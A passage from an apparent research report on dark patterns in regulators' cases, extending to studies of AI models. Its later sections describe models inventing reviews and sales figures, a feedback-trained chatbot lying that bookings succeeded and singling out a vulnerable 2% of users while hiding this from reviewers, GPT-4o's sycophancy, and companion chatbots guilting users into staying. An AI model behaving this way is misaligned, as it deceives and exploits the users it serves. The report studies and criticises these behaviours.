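| Trivago's top offer | Staff wrote the layout and scoring rule | Planned | Court judgment | Court finding |
| Uber's taxi estimates | Staff wrote the formula | Planned, with no check for accuracy | Court judgment | Court finding |
| TikTok's runs of similar videos | Nobody wrote the sequence | Assembled by software | Commission summary | Preliminary findings |
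| Infinite scroll and autoplay (TikTok, Meta) | Staff | Not known | Commission summaries | Preliminary findings |
| Meta's reporting forms | Not known | Not known | Commission summary | Preliminary findings |
| Temu's sales messages | Not known | Not known | Commission announcement | Promises accepted, no fine |
| Google's and Facebook's cookie notices | Not known | Not known | CNIL announcement | Fines |
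| Epic's shop timers | Not known | Not known | ACM announcement | Fine, disputed by Epic |

Seven of the 19 designs were probably selected or kept because of test results. People planned six, software assembled one, and the origin of the other five is unknown.

None of the 19 designs is machine-generated. JustAnswer's message comes closest because a chatbot delivered it, but the company was comparing two fixed wordings, which people presumably wrote. The list is too short to rule out that some regulator has acted over an interface that software both generated and selected. Researchers have begun to study such interfaces, for example in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026).

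Tests may have helped to preserve some of the six planned designs, since none of these companies has published a complete log of its experiments. Iliad, Amazon's cancellation process, has the most doubtful classification of the six. According to Katten, FTC lawyers showed at trial that Amazon had calculated how much revenue each new obstacle to cancelling brought in. If those figures came from experiments, Iliad was test-retained. If Iliad and the five unknown designs all depended on tests, the number of designs that did would rise from seven to 13, so their share could be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds.

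That range describes only these 19 designs, several of which were included because tests appear in their files. Five of the seven designs linked to tests come from FTC complaints and none from a European authority, while all five designs of unknown origin come from European cases. Companies operating in Europe, both European and American, surely run A/B tests too, so the count reflects what each regulator looks for and publishes more than where dark patterns come from.

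### Looking beyond the companies regulators sue

Regulators sue few companies. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists 76 cases for injunctions, refunds or penalties at the end of June, including merger challenges and cases against debt-relief schemes and used-car dealers. Researchers can examine far more websites by crawling them with software that visits the pages and saves what it finds.

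The best-known crawl of shopping sites, *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), is now seven years old. The researchers used software to visit about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 popular sites, put products in the cart and go on to the checkout without buying anything. Other software grouped similar text, and the researchers read through the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of those crawled. This is a minimum, because the method missed tricks that rely on colour or size and didn't cover home pages or anything after a purchase.

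Many of the 1,818 dark patterns, such as truthful messages that stock was low, were legal in most places. Mathur and colleagues confirmed deceptive messages on 183 sites, about 1.7% of those they visited. More popular sites were more likely to have dark patterns. Testing could explain this, since busy sites can test more, but so could their larger marketing staffs and bigger budgets for tools.

Newer crawls don't update the 11.1% figure, because they cover other kinds of website. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) searched for nine types of dark pattern in cookie notices on a large scale and reports that they "remain widespread". *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) used AI agents to check 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The agents did best when the trick was visible in one place, and worst when finding it meant going through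 several steps or noticing that something was missing. The detection tool in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* also missed tricks several clicks into a site. Automated sweeps are therefore likely to undercount designs like Iliad, which are among the most harmful.

A crawler also can't see why a company chose a page. But the text and code it collects sometimes contain clues.

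### Planning, ready-made tools and copying

Mathur and colleagues found 157 countdown timers that restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer continued. Dickinson takes these false timers as a sign of intent to mislead. That is reasonable, because somebody normally has to set a deadline and know whether the sale will end then, and a test that shows the timer raises sales couldn't make the deadline false.

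Confusing wording can win a test without anyone meaning to trick people. Dickinson gives the extreme example of a test in which swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons gets more people to join a mailing list. As a rough guide, a design that relies on an invented fact was probably planned by someone, while one that relies on layout or phrasing could have come from either a plan or a test.

The plan may have come from a supplier rather than the shop. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside suppliers of "activity notifications", pop-up messages such as "35 people added this item to cart", and found their code on 1,066 of the shopping sites. The most common supplier, Beeketing, was on 406 of them. Its software let shops enter made-up sales, and the e-commerce platform Shopify temporarily removed the software during an effort to stop deceptive practices. Another supplier, Boost, had a page titled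 "Fake it till you make it" that explained how to create fake orders.

Not all of those 1,066 sites were deceiving people. The crawl found 313 activity notifications, and the researchers confirmed that 29 were deceptive, though they couldn't check the ones that shops generated on their own servers. The evidence about false stock levels is more direct. Of 17 shops that displayed invented figures, eight got them from outside code, including two popular Shopify plug-ins. Most of the 17 lowered the number on a fixed schedule, and one picked it at random. The software produced these numbers by following a rule that a person had written, not by learning from customers' reactions.

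Small shops have a good reason to buy or copy designs instead of testing them. In the invented subscription test, a company would need about 6,700 visitors for each page to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 5%. A shop with 100 visitors a day would need about four and a half months to run that test.

Copying is harder to document, because a company that copies a rival rarely leaves a record of it. The best example among the 19 designs is StubHub's return to showing fees late in the purchase, since its rivals already left fees out of their advertised prices. In June 2026 the FTC alleged that Genesis Tech, a group of 15 companies, repeated the same dark patterns across fitness apps, PDF editors and a horoscope service, according to The Next Web's *FTC shuts down $250 million subscription scam network*. Reuse by companies under common control is only weak evidence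 of copying between competitors.

Copying and ready-made tools can also spread the results of tests. Suppose one large retailer finds by experiment that a vague button sells more subscriptions, and 50 smaller shops copy it. A researcher with all 51 companies' records would find a test at only one of them, even though all 51 buttons came from that test. A supplier could spread a message that tested well even faster by making it the default for its customers.

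### How the case files are biased

The FTC describes tests mainly when they help prove its case. Against Credit Karma, the FTC (2022) cited A/B tests as proof of the company's knowledge, though it also had customers' complaints (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2022). In a case where the complaints alone were strong enough, the agency's lawyers might not describe the tests.

Regulators also have no reason to describe tests in which a clearer page did better, because the company would have adopted that page and nobody would have sued over it. Most of JustAnswer's A/B tests didn't involve prices or subscription terms. The company tried different photographs, for example, and compared the heading "Get your answer in minutes" with "Fix your laptop's power issue now". The public files therefore contain some of the cases in which testing favoured a confusing design, but almost none of the cases in which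 it didn't. They show that this can happen, including at large companies, but not how often.

Settlements end cases before witnesses can explain the documents. When courts do rule, they may decide simpler questions. *FTC Wins Partial Ruling On Doxo's Online Signup Practices* (Adlin, 2026) reports that a judge found in May that the bill-payment service Doxo had broken federal law by taking customers' payment information before disclosing its subscription terms. The ruling against Amazon was on the same point. A judge can decide this by looking at the order of the screens, without asking how the company designed them.

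Companies also ask for redactions, which tend to cover internal research. The January version of the JustAnswer complaint omitted the number of people who had told the company they didn't know about the recurring membership, which was 679,035 in under four and a half years. The FTC's public complaint against Amazon redacts Amazon's September 2020 estimate of how many Prime subscribers didn't know they had subscribed.

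Small firms may have no internal documents discussing their designs, since the owner of a small shop can switch on a fake countdown timer without telling anyone. Amazon's managers debated Prime in long memos. Detailed evidence of testing will therefore come mostly from large companies, even if small ones account for much of the deception.

### What silence about testing means

Around mid-2024, JustAnswer removed the monthly fee from above the card details on most of its payment forms and left it in the small print. The complaint doesn't mention a test behind that change, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows.

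Suppose companies tested 80 out of 100 such designs, and complaints mention 30% of those tests. Complaints would then mention 24 tests and leave out 56. Adding the 20 untested designs gives 76 with no test mentioned, of which companies tested 56. So when a complaint doesn't mention a test, the chance that there was one falls only from 80% to about 74%.

If p is the share of designs that companies tested and m is the chance that a complaint mentions an existing test, then the chance that a design was tested when the complaint doesn't mention a test is p(1 − m)/(1 − pm). If p is 80%, that chance is about 29% when complaints mention 90% of existing tests and 79% when they mention only 5%. European announcements are probably close to the 5% case. FTC complaints that seek civil penalties should be more informative because the agency has to prove knowledge, but it can often do that without evidence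 of a test.

A company's direct answer, such as X's about its checkmark, is stronger evidence than silence, because silence may only reflect which evidence a lawyer chose to use.

The 74% also reflects only whether a test existed, so it is not the share of dark patterns that optimizers found. A company may have tested a design and then adopted it for some other reason. If tests were decisive for 40 of the 80 tested designs, and complaints were equally likely to mention any test, then 28 of the 76 cases where the complaint mentions no test would involve a decisive one, or about 37%.

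### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be complete experiment logs from randomly chosen companies, including some that nobody has accused of anything. A regulator or research group could collect every test that 200 subscription businesses ran on their sign-up and cancellation pages over five years. Each entry would need the versions, dates, metric, results and the decision that followed.

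People who didn't know the results could then judge which version in each pair was clearer. If the clearer version won most of the time, ordinary testing would usually help customers, and the cases in the table would be exceptions. If it nearly always lost, Willis's argument that optimizers will deceive would have much stronger support. Either finding would include a count of all the tests that could have gone wrong, which the case files lack.

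Clarity ratings would still be only indirect evidence of what customers believed. Interviews like JustAnswer's, or a short survey after each sign-up, would show whether the extra customers understood the offer. To tell whether a design came from testing, planning or copying, researchers would also need the first drafts, the messages in which staff proposed them, and any contracts with suppliers. If software assembled or wrote the page, they would need the parts or instructions people gave it and a record of everything it displayed.

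Companies may not have kept all these records, and some would resist handing them over. But even one company's full log could be useful. JustAnswer's, for example, would show whether the company moved the fee into the small print in 2024 because of a test.

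## Manipulation learned or produced by AI models

None of the 19 designs in the enforcement record is known to be machine-generated, so the evidence about AI models comes mostly from experiments, audits of apps and one company's account of its own mistake. A model can come to produce manipulative pages or messages in two ways. It may reproduce tricks that were common in the text and code it learned from. Or it may find manipulation for itself, because its training or a later test on live users rewards whatever wins approval, sales or attention.

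A model that copies dark patterns from its training data will produce them as soon as it is released, and anyone can measure how often before then. If a model learns from rewards instead, it may start out honest and become less honest with each round of training.

### Shopping pages written by language models

A language model learns to predict text, including code, so it can turn a one-line request into a working web page. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models to build 15 ordinary parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for cancelling a membership. They told each model to act as an expert web developer, make the part closely resemble a real shopping site, and write the finished text. They also asked it to explain its colours and layout, what would make the part appear, and what a user could do with it.

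The researchers varied the goal across three sets of instructions. One gave no goal, a business version listed nine rules, including maximizing sales, the conversion rate and time on the site, and a user version listed seven, such as giving clear feedback and making tasks efficient. Six attempts at each combination produced 1,080 components (4 × 15 × 3 × 6). Designers then looked for dark patterns in the components and counted a pattern only if at least two of them had identified it.

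| Goal in the instructions | Components with at least one dark pattern | Dark patterns found in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business | 68.3% | 504 |
| User | 46.7% | 263 |

Overall, 55.8% of the components had at least one dark pattern. The increase under the business goal was statistically significant, but the decrease under the user goal was not. The type of component mattered more than the goal. All 72 banners advertising deals had a dark pattern, as did 82% of the cancellation screens, but only 6% of the search panels did.

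These rates depend on a broad definition, which includes designs that few regulators would sue over on their own. About a fifth of the dark patterns used colour to encourage action, such as a bright red or green main button. Another tenth or so left out information, often a privacy policy on a sign-up form, which a real site might link to elsewhere on the page.

The comparison between goals is more reliable because the designers applied the same definition throughout. But they also used the models' explanations as evidence, and a model told to maximize sales is more likely to explain a red button by its effect on sales. Some of the increase may therefore come from how the models explained their designs rather than from the designs themselves.

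Chen and colleagues also compared their results with Mathur and colleagues' crawl of shopping sites. Tricks of layout and visual emphasis made up 63% of the dark patterns from the models but under 6% of those on human-made sites, where social pressure and urgency dominated. Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely more on visual steering than human designers do. But the crawl could not detect tricks that depend on colour or size, which probably explains much of the gap.

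In a smaller follow-up with two models and six types of component, Chen and colleagues tested instructions meant to prevent dark patterns. Dark patterns appeared in 49% of components when the prompt simply asked the model to avoid deceptive design and in 39% when it listed human values such as informed consent and autonomy, compared with 54% when it gave no goal. Each group had only 72 components, so the differences could be due to chance.

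### When the model invents the facts

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), twenty participants used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to build a web page for an invented sneaker company. Each requested a basic page and then asked twice for changes that would serve a business goal, such as getting more newsletter sign-ups. The researchers excluded anyone who mentioned a particular element, such as a button, or used a word like "force", so that the design decisions would come from ChatGPT.

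Fourteen of the 20 first drafts had no dark patterns, but all 20 final pages had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The count is broad enough to include placing the company's own shoe first on the page, but it also includes 11 customer endorsements for a shop with no customers. In one case, ChatGPT proposed the message "Over 10,000 units sold". ChatGPT did not warn participants about any of the dark patterns. Only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about the social implications.

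A developer might treat invented reviews as placeholders to replace before the site opens, so they would deceive people only if someone published them unchanged. An inexperienced user could easily do that when the page looks finished.

This weakens the inference, usually reliable in older cases, that a person planned a false deadline or an invented sales figure. A shop owner who asks a model only for a page that sells more could publish a false deadline without deciding to. The owner would still be responsible under consumer law, which doesn't require intent. The chat history might also prove what the owner knew. In one reply, ChatGPT recommended a countdown timer to "create a fear of missing out (FOMO)", which states the purpose more clearly than most of the company memos that the FTC has obtained.

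The models in both studies had no access to customers or sales figures, so no optimizer was at work when they wrote the pages. The usual explanation for the dark patterns in those pages is that models learn from a web full of them and treat them as normal. Lin makes this argument in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* and plans to audit 600 generated designs, but has no results yet. The argument is plausible, though neither Chen and colleagues nor Krauß and colleagues examined any training data. ChatGPT justified its choices in terms from marketing handbooks ("social proof", "scarcity"), so advice about selling may have influenced it as much as examples of web pages. If businesses first found some of these designs by testing, the models are also spreading the results of those tests.

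*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* argues that AI systems already adapt dark patterns to each user, for instance by timing prompts for when the user is tired, but it offers no data on this. Its only experiment tests a detection tool on 2,100 web pages, half of them with dark patterns. The tool detected 88% of the pages that had them. The experiment doesn't establish whether a person or a machine designed the pages.

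All the models that Chen and Krauß tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Both studies found, across several companies' models, that a business goal leads to designs that a neutral request does not, so this finding is the most likely to remain true.

### How training on approval can teach manipulation

After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further to give answers that people want. One cheap source of guidance is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a chatbot's replies. Training on them works as a loop:

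1. The model answers a large number of users.
2. Some of those users rate the answers.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that answers like the approved ones become more likely and answers like the disapproved ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model answers more users, and the process repeats.

Each round of training is like an A/B test with thousands of variants that no person wrote. The score doesn't show why people approved of an answer, just as a count of sign-ups doesn't show why people signed up. A false answer gets the same approval as a true one until the user finds out it is false.

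Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this loop on a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users, and the researchers gave these simulated users habits that a manipulative chatbot could exploit. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if told about it, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for advice about something harmful they were considering, such as trying a drug, and the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. In a third, it encouraged violence, theft and drug use when users wanted encouragement.

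The model had shown almost no harmful behaviour before this training, but it appeared within a few rounds. Although the researchers created the conditions that rewarded lying, the model found lies that fitted those conditions without anyone writing them or listing them as options. This is the clearest demonstration so far of an optimizer discovering manipulation for itself, and it supports Willis's argument that optimizers will deceive when deception is rewarded.

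### Targeting a vulnerable minority

Williams and colleagues then changed the simulated users so that only 2% would reward bad advice, and let the chatbot read a short description of each user's character. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

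Suppose 98 out of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A chatbot that can tell the users apart and give each what they approve of gets 100, so training favours it. The gain is small, but the score includes no penalty to offset it.

A reviewer would struggle to notice the manipulation. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98^50). At that rate, the trained chatbot also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. A web page that confuses only tired visitors is similarly hard to catch, but here the software also writes the message.

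The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot went from lying about bookings to talking people out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to recognize as manipulation because a helpful travel agent might ask the same question.

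The experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic, particularly in the setting where people try something harmful and then rate the chatbot highly. The experiments show what training does when feedback rewards manipulation, but not how often real feedback rewards it. The 2% result partly answers this objection, because the manipulation required only a few exploitable users. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and co-authors in which real people rated the answers, and training on such ratings made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

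### Models that compete for buyers

A reward based on sales is closer to the rewards in the enforcement cases. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches for electronic products from their Amazon descriptions. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitches and, in a second version, also on the customers' comments. They ran similar contests for votes in elections and for attention on social media. They instructed all the models to stay truthful.

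El and Zou give the example of a case for a sports watch. Neither the original description nor the untrained model's pitch mentioned what the case was made of, but after training on customers' comments the model advertised "soft and flexible silicone material". El and Zou point out that such a claim could be deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

Both models, Qwen and Llama, wrote misleading sales pitches more often. Qwen's share of misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about nine to 15 in 1,024 products. This was the largest relative increase, at 57%, but from a very low level. Llama's share rose from 2.28% to as much as 2.60%. On social media, Qwen's rate of disinformation almost tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Across the two models and five kinds of bad behaviour, nine of the ten measures got worse.

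The sales results are a poor fit for El and Zou's description of this as a bargain in which models become more successful but less honest. Training raised Qwen's success with customers by about half a percentage point at most, although its misrepresentation rose the most in relative terms. Llama's success rose by about six points, with a smaller relative rise in misrepresentation. If false claims won customers, the opposite pattern would be more likely. The false claims may instead be a side effect of learning to write vivid, specific copy, which can lead a model to make up details.

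Misleading descriptions that were only a side effect of training would still deceive buyers. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so its persuasiveness extended beyond simulated customers. If a retailer generated one pitch for each of a million products, and the rate of misleading pitches rose as much as Qwen's did, it would publish about 5,000 more misleading pitches.

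Even a goal that sounds kind can have this sort of effect. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and co-authors, who trained models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models became more sycophantic and less reliable, especially with users who expressed vulnerability.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains what went wrong, is the best public evidence of an optimizer producing manipulative behaviour in a real product. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

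OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score each answer on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

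An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings carry 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The change happens once users' ratings carry more than a third of the weight, even if nobody has decided that flattery is acceptable.

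OpenAI then had a chance to catch the problem before launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it required for a launch measured sycophancy. A/B test results suggested that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some of the expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it at length, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

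The launch finished on 25 April. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. It has called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let such problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### What the testers had warned about

The Decoder, summarizing an investigation by the *New York Times*, reports that the new version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. It also reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the model was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway to prioritize engagement. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. As in the Amazon case, the difference matters because a company that overrides an accurate warning knows what it is releasing, which is worse than misjudging a vague unease.

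The problem also seems to have begun before the update. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the *Times* investigation. The Decoder adds that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had problems with sycophancy. The April update therefore can't fully explain the problem, and the thumbs-up signal may have made an existing tendency worse.

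In the terms used for interfaces, GPT-4o's flattering sentences were machine-generated and the model itself was test-selected. Staff approved the release, as they would have approved a page that had won a test, but they couldn't read in advance the model's answers to hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI reversed its decision in days, whereas Hopper and Amazon kept their confusing screens for years. One reason is that the flattery was so obvious that users filled social media with examples of it (Fortune, 2025). A model that flattered only when users were unlikely to notice would have drawn fewer complaints and perhaps produced better test results. Fortune also quotes Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo as saying that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

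### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and most earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. On each app, they ran 200 conversations in which a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving.

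Five of the apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time on average. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving early, some hinted at a secret or a photograph, and some ignored the goodbye. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter.

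De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
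| There is one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| It grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, and enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. About three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, so counting messages as engagement would include their protests.

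Participants probably had less reason to stay than a devoted user, because they had no relationship with the chatbot and had just finished a compulsory session. But they were also in a paid study, which may have made them more polite and so more likely to stay. The delays were short, so the harm from delaying a single goodbye is slight.

In another experiment, the manipulative replies made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticize it to others. Needy and coercive replies had the worst effects. This partly supports Hurwitz's view that customers punish bad design. But the curiosity hook, the reply that kept people longest, was neither needy nor coercive, so an optimizer that tracked both engagement and cancellations would probably settle on it.

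The audit doesn't show how the apps came to behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies build the tactics in, and the contrast with Flourish suggests that a company can avoid them. But a company could have instructed its chatbot to reply this way, trained it for engagement, or failed to stop it from imitating clingy characters in fiction. Character.ai and PolyBuzz offer millions of characters, many created by users, so a possessive boyfriend who grabs someone's arm may be playing a part a user wrote. Telling these explanations apart would require the companies' instructions and training records.

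### Official action on chatbots

Regulators have begun to ask for such records. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, and they don't accuse any company of breaking the law. The answers may include the engagement tests that no outsider has seen.

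State attorneys general have addressed the models' behaviour more directly. In December 2025 dozens of them wrote to leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, warning that sycophantic and delusional outputs might break state law. They asked for independent audits and for a way to notify users who had received harmful answers. The letter isn't binding, but it makes it harder for the companies to claim later that they were unaware of the risk.

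Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, in January 2026 over harm to children. The state's allegations concern dangerous conversations more than techniques for keeping people online. The FTC's case against JustAnswer has more in common with the older cases about payment pages, because the company's chatbot used fixed wording. In Europe, the AI Act's ban could cover manipulation that a model learned by itself, but only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

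### Where the likeness to interface testing fails

Training a model on approval and testing a sign-up page both rely on a score that rises whether people are well served or misled, and this is the flaw that matters most here. In the GPT-4o episode, as in several interface cases, the metrics were good but staff were uneasy. But much of what makes interface cases provable is missing when the manipulation happens in conversation.

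A regulator can take a screenshot of a web page and compare it with the clearer version that lost the A/B test. This is harder with a chatbot, because an answer may never appear again in the same words, and training adjusts the model gradually without producing a specific alternative to each sentence. The closest equivalent is an earlier version of the model. OpenAI had one to compare with its update, so a regulator could ask for that comparison, but it would explain the general change in behaviour better than it would any particular conversation.

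Users are also less reliable at reporting manipulation by a chatbot than false beliefs about a purchase. Someone who thought a trial was free can say so in a survey, and researchers can check that belief against the actual terms. Shi and colleagues had 34 people compare manipulative and neutral chatbot replies in 11 scenarios. Participants readily noticed intrusive questions and commercial bias but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness, and a few preferred the manipulative reply even after recognizing it. Willis's proposal to ask customers what they thought they had bought would therefore miss much of the harm, because a flattered user may have no false belief about the product and no complaint. Shi and colleagues define these dark patterns by their effect on users, "whether intentional or emergent". This definition avoids the question of intent, but the effect is still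 hard to measure.

A misleading button affects only the page it is on, and a company can remove it. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour AI models learned in one setting often carried over to others, so correcting the conversations a regulator complained about might leave the behaviour in place elsewhere.

Written evidence of intent may also be misleading when a model does the manipulating. At Hopper, employees wrote that they were tricking users, and the FTC could quote them. Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered, and the text almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. A lawyer looking for evidence of intent in such text would find mostly apparent concern for the customer, even though the reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

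## Remedies and rules for systems that optimize

Suppose a regulator orders the subscription company from the earlier example to take down one misleading page. The company's software can reach 243 pages, nine of which lead people to believe they won't be charged, so eight misleading pages remain. If the software still optimizes only for sign-ups, it will tend to find one of them.

A remedy can also target the company's records, its profits, the metric its software optimizes, or the experiments it may run. So far, regulators have relied mostly on rules about web pages and on payments.

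### Rules about the page

The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025), which ended the Amazon case, sets requirements for Prime's American sign-up pages. Amazon must give customers a clear way to decline, and the order rules out wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping". The button for joining must mention Prime. The page must state the price and that the membership renews. Cancelling must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming, and members must be able to cancel in the same medium they used to join.

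Requiring specific wording limits an optimizer more than banning wording does. In the invented example, all nine misleading pages depend on a vague button such as "Continue". If a rule requires the button to read "Start paid plan", the software can still choose among 81 pages, and none of them is misleading. The requirement to mention Prime also rules out "Get FREE two-day shipping" in every colour and layout.

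The software could still vary whatever the order leaves open, such as how often Amazon repeats the offer. The order's general bans on misrepresentation and on charging people without their informed consent would cover a new trick, but somebody would have to notice it first. The independent supervisor that Amazon pays for monitors the refunds and doesn't check the pages.

The order lasts ten years and covers only Prime in the United States, or a programme that replaces it. If Amazon's tests favoured a similar design for another subscription, the FTC would have to start a new case.

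### Rules about records

Credit Karma's settlement requires it to preserve its research on customers. According to the FTC, this includes A/B and multivariate tests, surveys, interviews, eye-tracking studies and recordings of what people did on the site. A few years later, an investigator could still see which wordings lost in testing as well as which won.

This duty would make it easier to prove afterwards what the company knew, and a manager who expects that may examine a winning page more closely. It wouldn't stop an optimizer from finding another misleading phrase. It also applies only to research the company chooses to do, so the company would still have an incentive to skip a survey that might reveal confusion.

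Amazon's order has stricter requirements for keeping screens but is vaguer about tests. Amazon must keep a copy of every unique screen in Prime's enrolment and cancellation processes, including whatever the links lead to, along with complaints and refund requests. Surprisingly, the order doesn't mention A/B tests, though the FTC's case relied heavily on them. The FTC could argue that test results fall under a general clause covering records needed to demonstrate compliance. If they don't, a future investigator would find both versions of a tested page but not the figures that led Amazon to prefer one.

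A better order would combine the two duties and require the company to give the reason for each decision. It could also require the company to tell the regulator whenever it tests a clearer version and rejects it. The regulator would then learn about another case like Project Lucent within weeks instead of years.

### Whether $2.5 billion is enough

According to the FTC's complaint, members pay $25 billion a year for Prime. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement equals about 10% of that, or roughly five weeks of fees. Regulatory Oversight's *Amazon Settles FTC Lawsuit Highlighting Regulatory Scrutiny of Subscription Practices* (2025) gives a higher figure for annual subscription revenue, more than $44 billion, which probably includes other services. By that figure, the settlement equals about three weeks of revenue. Del Rey (2025), in *Why Amazon actually got off easy*, calculated that the settlement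 was about 13 days of the whole company's profit.

Amazon could end up paying as little as $2 billion, because unspent refund money returns to the company once customers have received $1 billion.

Most members joined Prime on purpose, so none of these comparisons is quite right. Deterrence depends on how much Amazon gained from the people who didn't. The FTC estimates that unwanted enrolment or obstructed cancellation affected 35 million consumers. The $2.5 billion settlement is about $71 for each of them, or less than five months of fees at $14.99. The public documents don't say how long the average affected person paid, but if it was longer than that, Amazon probably gained more than it paid in the settlement, since members who don't use their benefits cost little to serve.

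The FTC's description of the refunds as "full relief" seems overstated. The order caps each refund at $51, less than four months of fees. Paying that amount to 35 million people would cost almost $1.8 billion, more than the refund fund contains.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it sued, called the settlement "a drop in the bucket for Amazon", according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reaches Record $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon over Prime Subscription Practices* (2025). A former senior official told Del Rey that the refunds were "not nothing" but questioned why the agency had settled so soon after winning important rulings. But the $1 billion civil penalty is the largest in any case about breaking an FTC rule, and a jury might have awarded nothing. The order also binds Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, the two Prime executives, for three years but doesn't require either to pay anything.

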